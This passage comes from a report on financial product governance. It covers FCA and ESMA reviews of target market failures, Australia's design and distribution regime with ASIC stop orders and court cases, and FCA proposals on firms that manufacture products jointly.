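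Two more reviews appeared in 2026. ESMA (2026) reports on how firms had built customers' environmental and social aims into their advice and target markets. In 2024 and 2025, 29 authorities examined 245 firms. (ESMA's breakdown of 153 credit institutions and 89 investment firms again adds up to slightly less than the total.) The FCA's *Products and services* (2026), published in July, draws on an October 2025 survey of 38 firms, in sectors from banking to funeral plans, and on what the FCA's supervisors already knew.

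None of these samples was random. In ESMA's 2021 exercise, authorities chose firms by criteria such as client numbers, market share and evidence from earlier investigations. Choosing firms that had already attracted attention would make the market look worse than it is, while choosing large firms might make it look better. The FCA describes the insurance manufacturers in its sample as broadly representative of the market. But all the reviews rely heavily on words such as "many" and "some", so readers can't calculate whether a failing has become more or less common.

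Supervisors also depended on written records, so when the FCA reports that an insurer could not show how it had approved a product, the insurer may have discussed it properly but kept no minutes. Poor records are still a problem for the firm itself. Some of the asset managers could not recall what checks they had made.

The table below sorts the main failures by the stage at which they occurred. A dash means the supervisor reported nothing specific about that stage.

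| Review | Defining the target market | Choosing how to sell | Passing information between firms | Acting on problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, contracts for difference, 2018 | Undefined terms such as "sophisticated" | Almost no provider showed robust checks on new distributors | Most firms had weak sales data | Little effective challenge to distributors |
| FCA, funds, 2021 | Almost no work on unsuitable customers | Uneven checks on distributors | Managers rarely received end-customer data | Uneven challenge, poor records |
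| ESMA, investments, 2021 exercise | Sometimes a formality, with too little detail | Strategy did not always fit the target market | Many distributors reported only when asked | Reviews sometimes too rare or too narrow |
| FCA, insurance, 2024 | Most descriptions too broad | Generic reasons, little scrutiny of commission | Thin information from manufacturers, feedback ignored | Very few products withdrawn or changed |
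| ESMA, sustainability, 2026 | Uneven detail, few negative target markets | – | – | – |
| FCA, several sectors, 2026 | Some generic descriptions | Many weak explanations | Good examples, no count of failures | Some firms did not measure whether fixes worked |

Poor definitions appear in all six reviews. Weak reasons for choosing a sales channel are nearly as common. The evidence on information and follow-up is more mixed, partly because the FCA designed its most recent review to collect examples of good practice.

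### Descriptions too vague to exclude anyone

In 2021, ESMA found that firms generally defined a target market and used ESMA's five categories. The exceptions were some firms that had written no target market for simpler products sold on an execution-only basis, which ESMA called an "obvious non-compliant practice".

More often, firms had defined a target market, but in too little detail to be of much use. Some had merged customers' finances and their tolerance for risk into one category. Several had described risk tolerance using only the summary risk indicator, a standard score in the EU's disclosure documents. This could miss risks that the score does not capture, such as exposure to a foreign currency. Others had put all their equity funds in one cluster, so a fund that bought shares in large European companies could have the same target market as one that bought shares in small companies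 in emerging markets.

The insurance descriptions were often just as broad. Some motor insurers defined their target market as "anyone who owns a car as it's a legal requirement", even though a policy may exclude certain vehicles or drivers. One income protection policy was aimed at anyone in paid employment, although some employees already have similar cover through work and others are close enough to retirement to live on savings. Its manufacturer also told distributors they could sell to people outside the target market. A private medical policy excluded conditions the customer already had, but its target market description did not mention this.

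The FCA also compiled a better motor insurance description from examples in its sample. It covers drivers aged 25 to 79 with no more than one motoring conviction in the past five years, and cars worth up to £75,000. It then lists people the policy would serve badly, including owners of electric cars and anyone who wants an excess (the part of a claim the customer pays) of less than £1,000.

Many of these details are underwriting criteria, the conditions an insurer uses to decide whom to cover. Insurers without a good target market description therefore already had much of the information they needed to write one. The difficulty of describing customers they had never met does not fully explain why their descriptions were vague.

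A vague description also weakens the distributor's check. In the 2018 review, most providers of contracts for difference could not define their target market properly, and many used words such as "experienced" or "financially literate" without explaining them. The FCA warned that a firm using such terms could conclude that the product suited most potential customers. A distributor given the same description might make the same mistake.

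Firms have had particular trouble with the negative target market. Only one of the eight asset managers appeared to have considered it, and that manager could not identify a specific group for its funds. The FCA also heard of a fund whose negative target market was investors who wanted to hold it for more than five years, even though the manager knew that some existing investors might do so.

In the sustainability exercise, ESMA found that only a few firms had considered customers who want sustainable investments when defining the negative target market for products without sustainability features. In the UK, the FCA reported in July 2026 that some firms used negative target markets to identify unsuitable customers. It also found that some sellers of higher-risk products could describe the risks but did not explain why their chosen customers should take them.

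### Sales channels chosen without good reasons

A precise target market has little effect if the firm's sales method reaches everyone. In 2021, firms often described their distribution strategy only by naming the type of service, such as advised or non-advised sales. ESMA accepted this for a simple product with a broad market, or where the firm allowed only advised sales, but not for a fairly complex product with a narrow market that clients could buy without advice, because naming the service does nothing to keep the wrong customers away. Some firms also misused the diversification exception as a reason not to define a target market at all.

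Manufacturers' checks on distributors have been uneven for years. In 2018, only one of the 19 providers of contracts for difference could show that it made robust checks before taking on a new distributor. In 2021, some asset managers told the FCA that such checks added little value. In 2026, the FCA found that some firms had checked whether their distributors met legal requirements but could not fully explain why those distributors' sales channels suited the target market.

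The FCA repeated in the 2026 review that firms do not have to oversee the compliance of others in the chain unless a contract or another rule requires it. Some of the weak explanations may come from uncertainty about how far a manufacturer's own duty goes.

Distributors' pay gives them a reason to sell too widely. At some firms selling contracts for difference, employees' pay was entirely variable. The FCA thought this greatly increased the risk of mis-selling, because employees might feel they had to reach a minimum level of sales.

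In insurance, supervisors were concerned about how much of the customer's money went to the distributor. Fewer than five of the 28 manufacturers could properly justify what they paid distributors. Where commission was a percentage of the premium, many had no way to stop it rising automatically. For example, a distributor on 30% would earn £60 from a £200 policy and £90 if the price rose to £300, without doing any more work. The FCA pointed out that a firm can't show a 50% commission is fair by comparing it with competitors' commissions if they all pay 50%.

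### Information that did not reach the other firm

All eight asset managers struggled to get information about end customers from their distributors, even when they asked for it. Managers said the requests were commercially sensitive and they felt unable to influence distributors. Some blamed their own size. The worst cases involved pooled nominee accounts, in which a platform holds many customers' investments under one name. If 5,000 people buy a fund this way, the manager may see only one large investor.

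The FCA accepted that this was hard but thought the managers had given up too easily. It said they seemed to put commercial relationships first. It wanted them to press distributors for trends in customer data and to record that they had done so. In the EU, ESMA found that a significant number of firms reported to manufacturers only on request, so a manufacturer that never asked might receive no reports. The British experience suggests that asking did not guarantee an answer.

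The insurance review is clearer about information passing in the other direction, from manufacturers to distributors. Manufacturers must carry out a fair value assessment, which compares the total price of a policy with what the customer gets for it, and must tell distributors the outcome. Some only sent an email confirming that they had done one. A distributor could not tell from this how much commission it could add before the policy stopped offering fair value.

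Most distributors nevertheless told the FCA that they had received all the information they needed. After reviewing that information, the FCA often disagreed, and it was concerned that in many cases distributors had kept selling despite the gaps. The rules require the manufacturer to supply the information and the distributor to obtain it, so each one's duty should have exposed the other's failure. In practice, a distributor had little reason to complain about a poor assessment if it did not know what an assessment should contain.

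Even good feedback from a distributor can go unused. One distributor decided that a policy did not offer fair value to its target market. It stopped selling the policy and told the manufacturer why, but continued to sell the manufacturer's other products. The FCA found no evidence that the manufacturer had recorded the feedback or considered it in its own reviews. Customers of other distributors could presumably still buy the policy.

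Communication also failed where two firms had designed a product together. Some insurers relied completely on the work of an intermediary that designed the policy, set its price and assessed its value. When the FCA asked these insurers for evidence of their own approval, all the documents and minutes came from the intermediary. Most insurers that had delegated work in this way could not show that they had adequate access to information about the product's performance.

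Firms can also distort information when they collect it from customers. In the sustainability exercise, some asked clients only about their preferences for the kinds of product the firm already sold. When firms asked what minimum share of an investment should meet the EU's definition of environmentally sustainable activity, the options were often below 10%. Firms told ESMA they had set the ranges to match the products available. Clients who wanted 60% might have had no way to say so, and a manufacturer relying on the answers would underestimate the demand.

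The best example of feedback working comes from July 2026. A firm learned from distributors' data that some buyers of one of its investment funds were outside the target market. It asked its wider network of distributors how common this was, and discovered that some had misunderstood its description of the target market. The firm clarified the description and its distribution strategy, and afterwards identified no more sales outside the target market.

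The manufacturer could not have found this mistake by rereading its own description, because the problem was how other people understood it. No single distributor could have known that others were making the same error. The correction was probably easy once the manufacturer had the data. However, this is one anonymous case, and the FCA doesn't say how many customers had bought the fund or whether the firm did anything for them.

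The same review gives other encouraging examples. One manufacturer learned through regular contact with a distributor that the distributor was making false guarantees about the benefits of its loans. The distributor then adopted a plan to correct this and changed its code of conduct. Another distributor sent complaints data to the manufacturer every week. Investment managers have also developed a common template for feedback from distributors. Some firms have found ways to deal with the problems of 2021, though the FCA does not give the proportion.

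### Problems that firms found but did not fix

In the 2021 exercise, ESMA found that firms did not always review their products often or broadly enough. Some firms left out relevant information about sales outside the target market, although such sales are the most direct sign that a target market is not working.

A firm can also carry out every review on time but use a test that none of its products would fail. One insurer investigated a product's value only if its claims ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, fell below 20%. Its products' ratios ranged from 20% to 60%. The insurer said it chose 20% because a few products were already at that level. The FCA said the insurer seemed to have chosen the threshold to avoid considering whether its products had value problems.

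Other insurers gave senior managers little more than red, amber and green ratings. The FCA saw products whose ratings suggested poor value, but no evidence that the firms' committees had noticed. Some firms had identified possible problems but then suspended, withdrew or changed very few products. When firms withdrew products, it was often for purely commercial reasons.

There were exceptions. One firm found that customers rarely claimed on a policy, so it cut the price and added benefits. When claims stayed low, it withdrew the policy. Some firms had set their thresholds to give warning well before a product stopped offering fair value. These cases show that the required reviews can work when managers choose a meaningful test and act on the result.

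The insurers also had plenty of warning. The FCA surveyed 96 firms in February 2022, seven months before the final deadline for complying with its stricter insurance rules, and told them it was disappointed by their lack of readiness. Two years later it was "very disappointed" that many firms still did not fully meet their obligations. It required firms to make changes and have senior managers confirm them in writing, and it made some firms withdraw products.

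European supervisors have responded more gently to the latest findings. ESMA rewrote its guidelines after the 2021 exercise. In 2026, because the wider rules on sustainable finance were under revision, it asked national authorities to prefer dialogue to enforcement on the sustainability requirements, except in cases of clear breaches or mis-selling. This is understandable, but it gives firms less reason to correct weak target markets quickly.

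By 2026 the FCA was also asking whether firms' corrections had worked. One firm noticed that some customers were paying for accounts they didn't use. It sent them reminders, after which both usage and cancellations rose. Another made cash machine withdrawal limits clearer in its app and trained its staff, and complaints about withdrawals fell by 45% over the next three months. But a lender that let customers rearrange their own repayments could report little except that the change seemed popular. Similarly, some firms that had sold outside their target market had investigated the cause and changed their distribution, but the FCA found it unclear how they had measured the effect.

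### Do target markets reduce customers' losses?

Supervisors have shown that many firms follow the process badly, but none of the six reviews shows how much customers gain when firms follow it well. In the insurance review, the FCA said it had not independently assessed the value of the products.

The closest thing to an outcome study is *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), in which four FCA economists examined a package of reforms to British home and motor insurance. Insurers had been raising prices each year for customers who stayed with them. From January 2022, the FCA banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. The package also made automatic renewal easier to cancel, required firms to report more data and, from October 2021, strengthened the product governance rules.

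After allowing for inflation and other influences, the economists estimated that the reforms had reduced motor insurance prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. They put the total saving over ten years at about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. The results on policy quality were inconclusive, since cover limits had risen but so had the compulsory excess on motor insurance.

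This is good evidence that regulation can lower prices, but not much evidence about target markets. The economists were mainly evaluating the pricing rule, which directly changed what insurers could charge. The product governance rules took effect at nearly the same time and applied to the same policies, so the two effects can't be separated in the price estimate. Better target markets also seem unlikely to have caused much of the fall, because in 2024 the FCA found many insurers still defining them poorly.

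Other regulators have data on losses but no estimate of what caused them. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, studied turbo certificates, which use leverage to magnify price changes in an underlying asset and expire early if the asset's price reaches a set threshold. Around three-quarters of buyers lost money between 2019 and 2023, and total losses exceeded €3.4 billion. The average loss was about €6,358 per investor, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin on Turbo Certificates*.

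The target market rules applied throughout those five years and did not prevent heavy losses on this product. But the figures cannot show whether losses would have been greater without the rules, or whether the buyers belonged to the target market. Some may have been experienced speculators who understood the risk and could afford to lose.

In the year to June 2016, before the MiFID II rules, 76% of customers who bought contracts for difference with advice or through a managed portfolio lost money. This British figure is almost the same as the German one, but the two cover different products, countries and periods, so they don't show that the rules had no effect.

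BaFin's findings on less speculative products were milder. It reported no systematic or serious deficiencies in how firms made and sold interest rate certificates and express certificates, two types of structured product, in *Investment certificates* (2025), but it found weaknesses in some institutions' product governance. Three of five manufacturers had failed to assess market risks adequately when designing express certificates, according to Finance Magnates' *BaFin Survey Finds Half of Clients Don’t Understand Structured Investment Products*. Many had overlooked that a rising market could end the product early and leave customers to reinvest at higher prices.

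A better test would compare the losses and complaints of customers inside a product's target market with those of similar customers outside it. Distributors already hold much of this data. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between the groups, since people who buy against a warning may also trade more recklessly. Comparing customers with and without the rules would be harder, because MiFID II applied to almost all investments at once. The EU exempted some simple bonds in 2021, but researchers would learn little from those about products as risky as turbo certificates.

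BaFin intervened directly in the sale of turbo certificates. It first proposed that firms could sell them to retail investors in Germany only under certain conditions, including a standard warning that seven out of ten retail investors lose money. It later adopted restrictions and gave firms until 16 June 2026 to apply them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin restricts trading in turbo certificates* (2025).

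## How Australia enforces target market duties

An Australian manufacturer must publish its product's target market, decide in advance which events would suggest that the target market is wrong, and stop selling the product if one of them happens. ASIC, the regulator, can also halt sales, and had done so 97 times by mid-2026. It has won court cases against a firm that never defined a target market, one that ignored signs that its definition was wrong, and one that promoted a risky fund to cautious savers.

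### What the manufacturer has to publish

The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Design and Distribution Obligations and Product Intervention Powers) Act* (2019) requires the manufacturer to write a target market determination. This document describes the customers the product is for, any conditions on distribution, such as limits on sales methods, and the events that would reasonably suggest the determination is no longer appropriate, known as review triggers. The manufacturer must also set deadlines for regular reviews and specify what information distributors must report and how often. The determination must exist before any firm markets the product to the public, and anyone can read it free of charge. Most ordinary company shares are exempt.

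A determination has to pass two tests. People who buy the product under the distribution conditions must be likely to belong to the target market, and the product must be likely to fit the objectives, finances and needs of people in that market. Suppose a fund locks up investors' money for four years. A determination that defines the target market as people who can wait four years might pass the second test, but it will probably fail the first if anyone can buy the fund online without answering any questions. ASIC (2023) objected to a determination of this kind for the Storehouse Residential Trust. The determination's only distribution condition was that customers had received general financial advice, and it set no conditions for direct sales, although direct sales seemed likely to occur.

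A distributor can ask customers questions to find out whether they are in the target market. The Act states that such questions are not in themselves personal advice. Without this provision, a firm might have avoided asking for fear of taking on an adviser's legal duties.

### The duty to stop selling

European manufacturers also have to identify crucial events in advance, but they can choose from several responses. In Australia, the default response is to stop selling. Under section 994C of the *Corporations Act 2001*, a manufacturer that learns of a trigger has no more than 10 business days to stop distributing the product, and it can't resume until it has reviewed the determination and, if necessary, replaced it. Within the same period, it must take all reasonable steps to tell its distributors to stop. Distributors also have up to 10 business days to do so after they learn of this.

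For example, a lender might set its trigger at more than 5% of new borrowers missing their first repayment. If it learns on a Monday that the figure is 7%, it must stop lending by the Monday two weeks later. If it warns a broker only on that last day, the broker could take another two weeks to stop. A harmful product could therefore stay on sale for four weeks, although both firms must act as soon as practicable and should usually be faster. Personal advice is exempt, so an adviser who has considered a client's circumstances may still recommend the product.

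The manufacturer chooses its own triggers, and could pick a threshold as undemanding as the British insurer's 20% claims ratio. The Act partly guards against this by also applying the duty to stop after any event that would reasonably suggest the determination is no longer appropriate, even if the manufacturer didn't list it. A firm commits a criminal offence only if it knew of the event, but it can face a civil penalty if it ought reasonably to have known.

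These rules have a gap when a product has several sellers. The manufacturer's duty to warn distributors depends on actual knowledge, and the distributors' duty to stop selling under section 994C depends on that warning. If the manufacturer carelessly overlooks the evidence, it breaks the law by continuing to sell, but section 994C does not oblige its distributors to stop.

Another duty partly covers this gap by requiring both firms to take reasonable steps that will, or are reasonably likely to, keep distribution consistent with the determination. What is reasonable depends on factors such as how much harm a wrong sale could do. A manufacturer that becomes aware of a significant dealing inconsistent with the determination must also notify ASIC within 10 business days. In the European system, distributors report such sales to the manufacturer, so the regulator may take longer to learn of the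 problem.

### Interim stop orders

When ASIC thinks a determination is defective, it can issue an interim stop order, which lasts 21 days unless ASIC revokes it sooner. The order generally prevents the firm from issuing the product to retail customers, giving them the product's disclosure document or recommending the product to them in general advice. If the firm does not fix the problem, ASIC can make a final order after hearing from the firm.

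ASIC can learn a lot by comparing a determination with the product, as a recent case shows. Stratfund, a fund operator, offered a product that lent money to property developers and had a minimum term of four years. According to ASIC (2026), Stratfund suggested in its determination that the product suited people who needed to withdraw money every year and who wanted to earn regular income or preserve their capital. It also suggested that they could put between 25% and 75% of their investable assets into the product. ASIC ordered a stop to sales of this product and a similar one. Stratfund lowered the share of assets to 25%, removed the references to income and corrected the information about withdrawals. ASIC lifted the orders on 20 July 2026.

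Customers who had already invested got little from this except ASIC's recommendation to check whether the products still suited them. A corrected document also does not prove that the right people will buy in future. But the fund was small, with about A$15 million under management, and ASIC could act without first proving that anyone had lost money.

ASIC has also used the power against much larger firms. In September 2025 it issued orders against funds run by La Trobe, an asset manager that, according to ASIC (2025), promotes itself as having A$20 billion in assets and more than 120,000 investors. ASIC (2025) objected that the target market determination for one of these funds, which invests in American private credit, suggested investors could put too much of their money into the fund and did not properly specify how long they should expect to invest.

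Only two of the orders up to July 2026 were final. ASIC made the first against Coral Coast, because customers in its target market risked financial hardship when they bought on credit and repaid through Centrepay, which deducts bills from welfare payments. Rewriting the target market would not have solved that problem, because the people at risk were the ones the arrangement was meant for.

ASIC now issues interim orders less often. Mondaq's *ASIC's enforcement priorities in design and distribution* counted at least 80 since October 2021, almost half of them in the preceding year, and reported no sign that enforcement would slow. The total was 88 in September 2024, so ASIC added only nine in almost two years. Firms may have written better determinations, or ASIC may have relied more on reviews and negotiated changes, but the number of orders alone doesn't show which.

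### Three court cases

By September 2024, ASIC had started five civil cases under the regime and won three. Each of the three tested a different duty.

Bit Trade, which ran the Kraken cryptocurrency exchange in Australia, had made no target market determination for a product that let customers borrow to trade. The main dispute was whether the rules covered the product, and the Federal Court found in August 2024 that they did because it was a credit facility. The court later ordered Bit Trade to pay A$8 million. Offering the product without a determination was itself the breach, so ASIC did not have to show that a better target market would have prevented any particular loss.

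The American Express case concerned two credit cards that carried the name of the department store David Jones. American Express had written determinations for the cards, but an unusually large number of people cancelled their applications, some because they had thought they were applying for a store loyalty card. On 19 July 2024, the Federal Court found that American Express had breached the duty to stop issuing a product within 10 business days once a firm knows, or ought reasonably to know, of a review trigger or similar warning sign. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) identifies the provision as section 994C(4), the civil rule that does not require actual knowledge. American Express had to pay A$8 million.

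A high rate of cancelled applications suggests that the sales method is attracting the wrong people. Customers who cancel avoid an unwanted debt, but others who are just as confused may keep the card. The signs were in the firm's own records, so it could not blame a distributor for failing to report them.

According to *Distributor dilemmas* (Bell, Zhang and Ragunathan, 2024), the first case about reasonable steps involved Firstmac, a lender and investment firm. Some of its customers held term deposits, which are savings accounts that pay a fixed rate for a set period. Bright Law's *Case note* names the accounts as the Business Term Deposit and the Stow It Term Deposit. Firstmac promoted a riskier managed fund to these customers and sent them the fund's disclosure document. Under the Act, giving someone that document counts as distribution, even if the person never invests.

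The court found against Firstmac in July 2024. As quoted in ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2024), the court asked whether a firm had "adequate systems, policies, practices, and procedures" to deal with risks it could reasonably identify. Firstmac had not adequately trained or supervised the investment specialist who spoke to potential customers, or given that person explicit directions on following the rules. In 2025 the court imposed an A$8 million penalty, which ASIC (2025) describes as the first against a distributor under the regime.

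Firstmac knew that these customers had put their savings into a product protected by a guarantee. It used its client list to find buyers, whereas a European distributor should use such knowledge to narrow the target market. Some term-deposit customers may also have had money they could afford to risk, but a firm needs a way to identify them before it promotes the fund to the whole group.

### What ASIC found in its reviews

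ASIC's reviews suggest that weak controls extend well beyond the firms it took to court. Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Trends in ASIC's interim stop orders* (2023) reports that all the manufacturers in ASIC's first review of investment products had arrangements for reviewing their determinations but could have made better use of triggers. ASIC then examined over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that customers trade directly with a firm instead of on an exchange, using a sample from more than 60 licensed firms (ASIC, 2023). ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2023) reports similar weaknesses there, including in how firms prepared their determinations. In both reviews, ASIC warned firms against relying too heavily on customer questionnaires.

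ASIC's review of reasonable steps ran from October 2023 to August 2024 and covered 19 manufacturers. Five offered medium-sized consumer loans, three sold funeral and accident insurance, six ran investment schemes and five sold contracts for difference. ASIC chose products with narrow target markets, where careless selling would do the most harm, so the results do not describe the whole financial industry.

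All 19 firms now had written policies for the duty, fewer advertised risky products to the general public, and none still asked customers simply to certify that they were in the target market. But some of the replacements for that certification were not much better. One firm required customers to confirm that they had enough money for living expenses, even if they had just said they were unemployed. When customers told another firm that they wanted a safe investment, which meant the product probably didn't suit them, it only asked them to confirm they understood that traders need a high tolerance for risk.

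Manufacturers were also lax in supervising distributors. Most of those using outside distributors checked basic matters such as solvency and licences, but only two assessed whether a distributor could keep to the determination. Many accepted a distributor's assurance that it was complying. Some distributors gave answers so general that they did not name the product, and the manufacturer did not follow up. A few manufacturers audited their distributors properly, and some stopped using outside distributors because direct sales were easier to supervise.

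Most of the firms did little or nothing to find out what happened to customers after the sale. One exception, a seller of contracts for difference, reviewed the product and its determination if the percentage of loss-making accounts rose by 10% in a year. This is a more useful trigger than complaints, because customers who lose money on a speculative product may blame themselves.

ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) describes a much larger review, between October 2024 and December 2025, of 52 firms selling contracts for difference. Many firms defined their target markets without basic facts such as customers' finances. Some said a characteristic "may or may not" put a person in the target market, without explaining when it would. Many had barely updated their determinations since 2021, despite ASIC's published criticisms, and a few updated theirs only days before ASIC visited.

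ASIC's direct pressure had more effect than its earlier reports. During the review, 39 firms changed their target markets, 44 improved their questionnaires and 42 began or improved monitoring of customers after the sale. ASIC also ordered FXCM to stop selling contracts for difference to retail customers because FXCM's target market determination included people with only a medium appetite for risk. FXCM had already agreed to remove this group, but not until February 2026. ASIC lifted the order once FXCM updated the determination.

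ASIC also reports that firms returned more than A$39 million to customers. Over A$36 million of that came from 28 firms that had broken a separate order limiting how customers could borrow to trade. The refunds are evidence that ASIC can get money back for customers, but not much evidence of how well target markets work.

ASIC's latest review covered nine firms offering options, futures or fractions of shares. ASIC reported in *MIU* (2026), its August market newsletter, that some firms offering options and futures let customers retake questionnaires without limit and did little monitoring afterwards. Five of the nine made improvements, two paused sign-ups for some products and one has since left the Australian market. ASIC had criticised repeated attempts at questionnaires for years, so firms selling one complex product apparently learned little from its action against firms selling another.

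### Public documents and private incentives

Publishing the determination makes some errors easy to find. Anyone could have noticed that Stratfund's product did not allow the yearly withdrawals its target market was supposed to need. In Europe, firms mainly share the target market description with each other, so outsiders are less able to check it. But the Australian document doesn't show who bought the product, and publication did not stop many sellers of contracts for difference from leaving vague descriptions in place for years.

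Preset triggers make it harder for a firm to dismiss a problem as too minor to act on once it appears, but they work only if someone collects the data. ASIC found that 85% of retail customers who traded contracts for difference based on options lost money in the year to June 2024. It thought firms might have noticed that the product or its target market was wrong if they had monitored the results. Across all contracts for difference, 68% of retail customers lost money that year, with net losses of A$458 million.

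Those figures come from the regime's third year, so the rules had not stopped widespread losses by then. They also predate most of the changes ASIC obtained in its large review. A fairer test would compare losses at the 42 firms that improved their monitoring with those firms' losses in earlier years, allowing for market conditions. Even then, ASIC's separate limits on borrowing would make the effect of the target market duties hard to isolate.

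Bright Law's *ASIC Regulatory Guide on product design and distribution obligations* lists firms' main concerns from the consultation, including how much detail they needed to give when describing a target market and how to treat products that are sold in bundles or that customers can adapt. ASIC (2020) replied that the duties require firms "to set their own boundaries", and kept its guidance to general principles because the regime covers so many kinds of product.

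This flexibility helps a firm with an unusual product, but the firm may not know its description is too broad until ASIC stops sales. Manufacturers had also predicted high costs. The Financial System Inquiry had expected firms with good practices to change little, but most of the 52 firms in the large review had to make changes, often substantial ones. These firms sold some of the riskiest products available to the public, so the Inquiry may still have been right about ordinary savings accounts or insurance. ASIC has not published a cost estimate in any of these reviews, so it is unclear whether the manufacturers' main objection was justified.

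## Products built by several firms, and when one may rely on another

Many financial products have more than one maker. A wealth manager may build a portfolio from other companies' funds, and a bank may design an option that another firm puts inside a structured product. Under current British rules, firms that make a product together divide the work in a written agreement. In June 2026 the FCA proposed to put most duties on whichever firm controls the product, and to let firms in the chain rely on each other unless they have reason for doubt.

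These proposals are not yet rules. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and any new rules should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026).

### What firms have to agree now

The UK has required written agreements between joint manufacturers of investments since 2018, and the Consumer Duty extended this approach to other retail products. Some firms were unsure whether the rules covered them, or what the rules meant for their dealings with partners. The FCA's December 2025 *Statement on firms working together to manufacture products or services* explains what supervisors look for. It sets no new requirements and does not cover general insurance, which has its own rules.

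Supervisors check that the firms have correctly identified everyone who helps make the product, and that their agreement matches what each firm actually does. An existing commercial contract can serve as the agreement. One firm can take on most of the work, and the firms do not have to make decisions jointly or oversee each other. But the FCA says responsibility should not be able to "slip between the cracks".

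A firm generally has to put right only the harm that it caused, unless a contract or another rule makes it answerable for someone else. Outsourcing is an exception. If a fund manager hires another company to answer customers' questions, the fund manager remains responsible for how that company treats those customers. If the FCA has also authorised the contractor, both firms will generally have duties.

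Firms may divide responsibilities only if the FCA regulates every partner or similar rules apply to them. In the FCA's example, a payment firm that develops products with an unregulated company must still meet all the relevant requirements itself. Otherwise it could assign a duty to a partner that the FCA has no power to punish.

### Who controls the product

A firm currently counts as a "co-manufacturer" if it can determine or materially influence how a product is made. The FCA wants to drop this term because it does not match usage in parts of the industry, and to classify manufacturers by how much control they have. A manufacturer with "substantive control" over the product would be a principal manufacturer, and any other would be a secondary manufacturer.

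The draft rules list five signs of substantive control. The firm:

- works on core aspects of the product's design or operation
- began the process of bringing the different contributions together
- coordinates the other manufacturers
- can make, approve or veto decisions about core aspects of the design, operation, distribution strategy or value, and has the expertise and resources to do this effectively
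- presents itself as the main provider, or one of the main providers.

The list is not complete, and the draft rules do not say how many signs are enough. The expertise condition is useful because a firm that has a contractual veto but no staff who understand the product does not really control it.

A principal manufacturer would have the full set of duties, including defining the target market, testing the product and assessing its value. A secondary manufacturer would have fewer duties. It would have to take reasonable care to consider how its contribution affects the product and its price, given what the other firms contribute, and to ensure that its contribution does not create a material risk of the product harming customers, failing to meet their needs or offering poor value. It would also have to provide any information that the principal manufacturer asked for and reasonably needed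 for its own checks.

The principal manufacturer would also have to ensure that a written agreement covered every manufacturer's contribution. The division of work would have to reflect the firms' actual arrangements and be reasonable given each firm's resources and expertise. For instance, a large bank could not leave a small partner to test a complicated option if nobody there was able to do it.

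A firm that outsources manufacturing would normally be the principal manufacturer, with its contractor as a secondary one. If the contractor decided core features of the product, it would become a principal manufacturer too. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's product without materially changing it would be a distributor.

### A portfolio, an option and a platform

The FCA illustrates the test with a model portfolio service, a ready-made mix of investments that financial advisers can recommend to clients. In this example, a wealth manager is the principal manufacturer because it designs the service and sets the target market, asset mix and charges.

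The wealth manager's portfolio includes a fund that the public can already buy through investment platforms. The wealth manager chose the fund independently and has no arrangement with the fund's manager about the portfolio. The fund's manager therefore has no duties for the portfolio, but it remains responsible for its own fund.

Another fund manager also supplies a fund, but it advises the wealth manager on the portfolio's overall structure and on how to use the fund within it. This makes it a secondary manufacturer. The two funds could be almost identical, and a customer could lose the same amount on each. But if the second fund manager suggests putting 40% of a cautious portfolio into its fund of risky company bonds, that advice creates a risk to the portfolio's customers even if the fund itself is sound. Under the draft rules, a firm's responsibility for its own conduct includes any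 advice, instructions or approval it gives to other firms in the chain.

In the structured product example, a manufacturer commissions a custom option from another firm. The manufacturer controls the finished product and is the principal. The other firm is a secondary manufacturer because it designs the option specifically for a retail product. In designing the option, it has to avoid causing foreseeable harm and provide fair value. The FCA also expects it to give accurate information when asked, for instance about what the option is worth and how it would behave in different market conditions. The manufacturer needs this for its own testing. For a product like ESMA's six-year note, the manufacturer would have to know exactly what happens when a share falls by about half.

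A third example, from the draft guidance, most closely resembles an AI model built into another company's application. A firm develops a modular investment platform for other businesses to use in their own services. A retail bank then commissions a version for its customers, and the developer builds it to the bank's specifications from parts of the original. The developer is the principal manufacturer of the original platform and must define a target market for it, even though the developer does not sell to the public. For the bank's version, the bank is the principal manufacturer and the developer is normally a secondary one. If the developer also had substantive control over the bank's version, both firms would be principal manufacturers.

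### Is the control test clear enough?

The law firm Travers Smith's *A lot of changes, not a lot of change* (2026) calls the test of substantive control vague and says firms will have to do extra analysis because the FCA has not drawn a clear line. It also argues that the present rules already let one firm take the lead without duplicating work. Most products probably have an obvious principal manufacturer, but the test will be harder to apply if, for example, one firm designs a product and another decides who may buy it. Both might be principals, and they would still have to agree who does what.

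Travers Smith also points out that the new terms do not appear elsewhere in the rulebook. Many investments fall under a separate chapter, PROD 3, which contains the British version of the MiFID II product governance rules. Where PROD 3 applies, it replaces the Consumer Duty's rules on product design but not those on price and value. A firm that makes a custom option might therefore have lighter duties on value, as a secondary manufacturer, while PROD 3 still treats it as an ordinary manufacturer. The FCA recognises that its proposals could affect firms subject to PROD 3 and asks whether to make similar changes there, but has not proposed any.

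The FCA's main answer to the charge of vagueness came in the consultation paper, before the law firms published their criticism. It said it had deliberately kept some room for judgement so that the rules would still work as business models changed. It had considered making a decision-making role or substantive control the test for whether the Duty covers a firm at all. It rejected this partly because a more binary test could encourage box-ticking, and partly because firms had already worked out how to apply the existing test and would have to start again.

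That second reason also counts against the FCA's proposal, because firms that manufacture products together would have to classify themselves by substantive control, even though it would not determine whether the Duty applies. However, the FCA is considering ways to reduce this work, such as a longer introduction period or applying the change only to new and materially amended agreements.

### Components and firms outside the Duty

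Whether the Duty applies at all would still depend on "material influence". A firm would be outside the Duty if it could show that its role was so limited or remote that it could not determine or materially influence customers' outcomes. The FCA's examples are providing IT systems, supplying factual information to another firm, and managing assets within tight limits set by an independent professional client. For firms within the Duty, each obligation would be in proportion to their ability to affect outcomes.

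In a July 2026 briefing, the law firm Freshfields calls this assessment "inherently judgment-based", but thinks the FCA's proposed list of excluded activities would give many wholesale firms (those that mainly serve other financial businesses) more certainty. Several of the exclusions cover components of retail products. The table shows how a supplier's position would change as it became more involved.

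| What the supplier does | Its position under the proposals |
|---|---|
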